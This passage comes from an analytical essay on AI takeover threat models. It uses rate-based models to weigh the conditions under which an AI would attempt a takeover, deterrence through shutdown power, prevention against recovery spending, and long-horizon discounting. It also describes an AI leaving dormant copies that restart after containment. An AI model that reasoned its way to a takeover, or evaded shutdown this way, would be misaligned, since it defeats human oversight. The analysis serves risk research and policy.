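Saklakov's assumption that every takeover succeeds is therefore more important than the assumption that success is permanent. If 40% of attempts failed and led to immediate shutdown, while the rest gave permanent control, the threshold for the AI with γ = 0.99 would fall from 48.75 to 9.1. If fewer than about 51% of attempts succeed, the AI does better not to attempt even a costless takeover.

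The model also assumes a single AI facing a united human authority, a constant shutdown risk, and the same reward per step before and after a takeover. An AI that expected much larger rewards after a takeover would accept worse odds. An AI that valued human control for its own sake would, in effect, attach a very large penalty to takeover and would cooperate at any value of q.

Saklakov extends the model to a game in which people know the AI's incentives. A peaceful arrangement can be stable only if the AI would lose by attacking, because otherwise people have reason to shut it down first. A high enough q can therefore change the predicted outcome from conflict to cooperation, but only if both sides believe q is that high. Gruetzemacher expects a similar deterrent effect from resilience, meaning infrastructure and institutions that can withstand both a rogue AI and the emergency measures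 against it. Leaders who know that the population could survive a shutdown of the power grid are more likely to order one, which makes the threat credible.

Readiness to shut AI systems down could also weaken deterrence, because the AI would have less to lose by rebelling. If it doubled the shutdown risk under human control to 2% but left q at 0.1%, the threshold for the AI with γ = 0.99 would rise from 39.8 to 56.5. In this model, humans deter a takeover by keeping the power to shut the AI down after one and by using that power sparingly beforehand.

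### Prevention or recovery?

Spending on prevention lowers the takeover rate λ. Spending on recovery can raise the escape rate μ (for example, by preserving skills and records) or lower the extinction rate δ (for example, by building refuges). Nobody knows what either kind of spending would achieve per dollar, so this section compares halving one rate with doubling another.

In a model with only H and A, halving λ and doubling μ have the same effect on the long-run share of time under human control, because that share depends only on the ratio of λ to μ. Over shorter periods, their effects differ greatly. The table gives the expected years of human control for a world that starts in H, with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001 before any spending.

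| Period | No spending | λ halved | μ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63.3 | 78.8 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 years | 108 | 211 | 116 |
| 1,000,000 years | 9,999 | 19,800 | 19,704 |

Over a century, prevention adds more than 15 years of human control, while recovery adds about five weeks. Recovery adds as much as prevention only over periods much longer than the mean escape time.

If the recovery rate μ is zero, doubling it achieves nothing, so recovery spending is useful only if it makes recovery possible. Gruetzemacher proposes turning cases where regaining control would be "impossible" into ones where it would be "extremely costly", using physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system can't get around. Robots could have hardware that requires regular cryptographic permission from equipment that people control. Power stations could have shutdown switches that no cyberattack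 can disable. These measures would also make a takeover harder, so they count as prevention too.

Adding extinction to the model favours prevention unless escape is already much more likely than extinction. The next table shows the chance that a world in H eventually reaches S, when λ and the rate of reaching S both start at 0.01 per year. Halving the extinction rate δ has the same effect as doubling μ, because the chance depends on δ and μ only through their ratio.

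| Escape rate ÷ extinction rate | No spending | λ halved | μ doubled or δ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 66.9% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

These results may seem to conflict with a well-known argument for spreading resources. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it without going extinct. A disaster causes extinction only if it gets through all three. *Defense in depth*, a short reference article, explains that if the chances of failure at each layer multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk, however large or small that chance was.

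That rule applies to the chance that a layer fails, which is not proportional to μ. In the chain, the recovery layer fails with probability δ/(μ+δ). If escape is a hundred times less likely than extinction, recovery fails 99% of the time, and μ must increase 102-fold to halve that chance. If the two are equally likely, μ must triple, and if escape is a hundred times more likely, μ must roughly double. A small recovery programme therefore achieves little when people are very likely to die out under AI control, though a large one might still be worthwhile if it cost little.

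Recovery spending probably helps most in the contested phase just after a takeover. In the earlier example, 60% of takeovers led to entrenched AI control. If food reserves and emergency plans made leaders willing to act sooner, and so raised the rate of retaking control from 0.2 to 0.3 per year, only 50% would. This would lower the long-run risk of entrenchment about as much as cutting the takeover rate by a sixth, but the two wouldn't have the same effect on the damage done in those first years. People might also regain control only briefly, since Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI could leave dormant copies that restart once people reconnect their networks.

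Most of this preparation has to happen before a takeover. *Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position paper, proposes research on a "Strategic Human Capacity Reserve" to counter the loss of skills that people delegate to AI. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) gives a reason not to wait. In its model, people keep their ability to adapt by exploring problems themselves. If AI replaces too much of this exploration, the high-skill equilibrium disappears, and skills can stay low even after people use AI less. The paper concludes that "prevention and recovery are different policy problems". It suggests letting people diagnose unusual, high-stakes cases before they consult an AI, and regularly testing how they handle unfamiliar tasks without one. Neither paper estimates how much such measures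 would raise μ.

### Should the distant future count at all?

One could object that a takeover would do so much harm within a few decades that nobody needs to think about year 10,000. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the low end of experts' estimates. The planner would accept AI certain to cause extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At an escape rate of 0.0001 per year, people would have only a 2% chance of escaping in that time.

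Ordinary discounting has a similar effect. At 1% a year, starting in H instead of A is worth

1/(λ + μ + 0.01)

discounted years of human control. With a takeover rate of 0.00001, that is 99.9 years if AI control is permanent and 98.9 if the escape rate is 0.0001. Without discounting, the figures were 100,000 and 9,091.

The objection shows that preventing a violent takeover is worthwhile whatever μ is. It doesn't settle how people who give weight to the distant future should compare prevention with other ways of improving that future. It also doesn't cover a takeover that leaves people safe and prosperous but powerless, where most of the loss, if there is any, might come later.

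Another worry is that tiny rates over vast periods can determine the whole result. In Tarsney's example, someone gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being one in a million or less. Those two guesses are enough to make reducing extinction risk at least 47 times as valuable as public health. In the chain, r can be that low only if takeovers and escapes are both extremely rare, so the result would depend on a very unlikely world in which both kinds of control are almost permanent.

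Tarsney finds this kind of reasoning uncomfortable but notes that there is no agreed way to limit it. How much the answer depends on tiny probabilities also varies with the inputs. An estimate based on larger risk-reduction programmes puts the effect of $1 million at about one in ten million, millions of times higher than Tarsney's cautious figure. Space settlement and a very low r might also be likely. But one reviewer of the paper suggested probabilities as low as 10^(−1000) for some of the most favourable assumptions about space settlement, which would cancel out any of the values in the model, though Tarsney considers that overconfident.

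It is practical to calculate the answer for several periods and see where it changes. With a takeover rate of 0.00001, starting in H adds 995 years of human control over the next 1,000 years if AI control is permanent, and 947 if the escape rate is 0.0001. Over 10,000 years, the figures are 9,516 and 6,065. Someone who doubts any forecast beyond the first 1,000 years can therefore ignore the question of permanence without much error, but not someone who looks 10,000 years ahead.

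### Could planning for recovery weaken prevention?

Spending money and expertise on refuges leaves less for preventing a takeover, and people who expect to recover might take more risks. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish preventing a catastrophe from avoiding a permanent outcome after one, but they point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both purposes. A recovery programme could therefore also strengthen prevention.

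In the chain with extinction, the long-run risk depends on the takeover rate multiplied by the chance that AI control ends in extinction. A programme that helps people recover from AI control can therefore still raise the risk if it weakens prevention. Suppose a programme doubles the rate of escape from AI control. If escape and extinction were equally likely before, the programme lowers the long-run risk as long as it raises the takeover rate by less than 50%. If escape was a hundred times less likely than extinction, a 1% rise in the takeover rate is enough to cancel the benefit.

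Gruetzemacher's deterrence argument suggests that the takeover rate could fall instead, but this depends on the type of preparation. The ability to cut an AI's power after a takeover might deter it from attempting one, but an archive or a remote shelter that helped people only after its rule had ended would not. Such preparations can be justified only by their value for recovery, and they carry the greater risk of drawing resources away from prevention.
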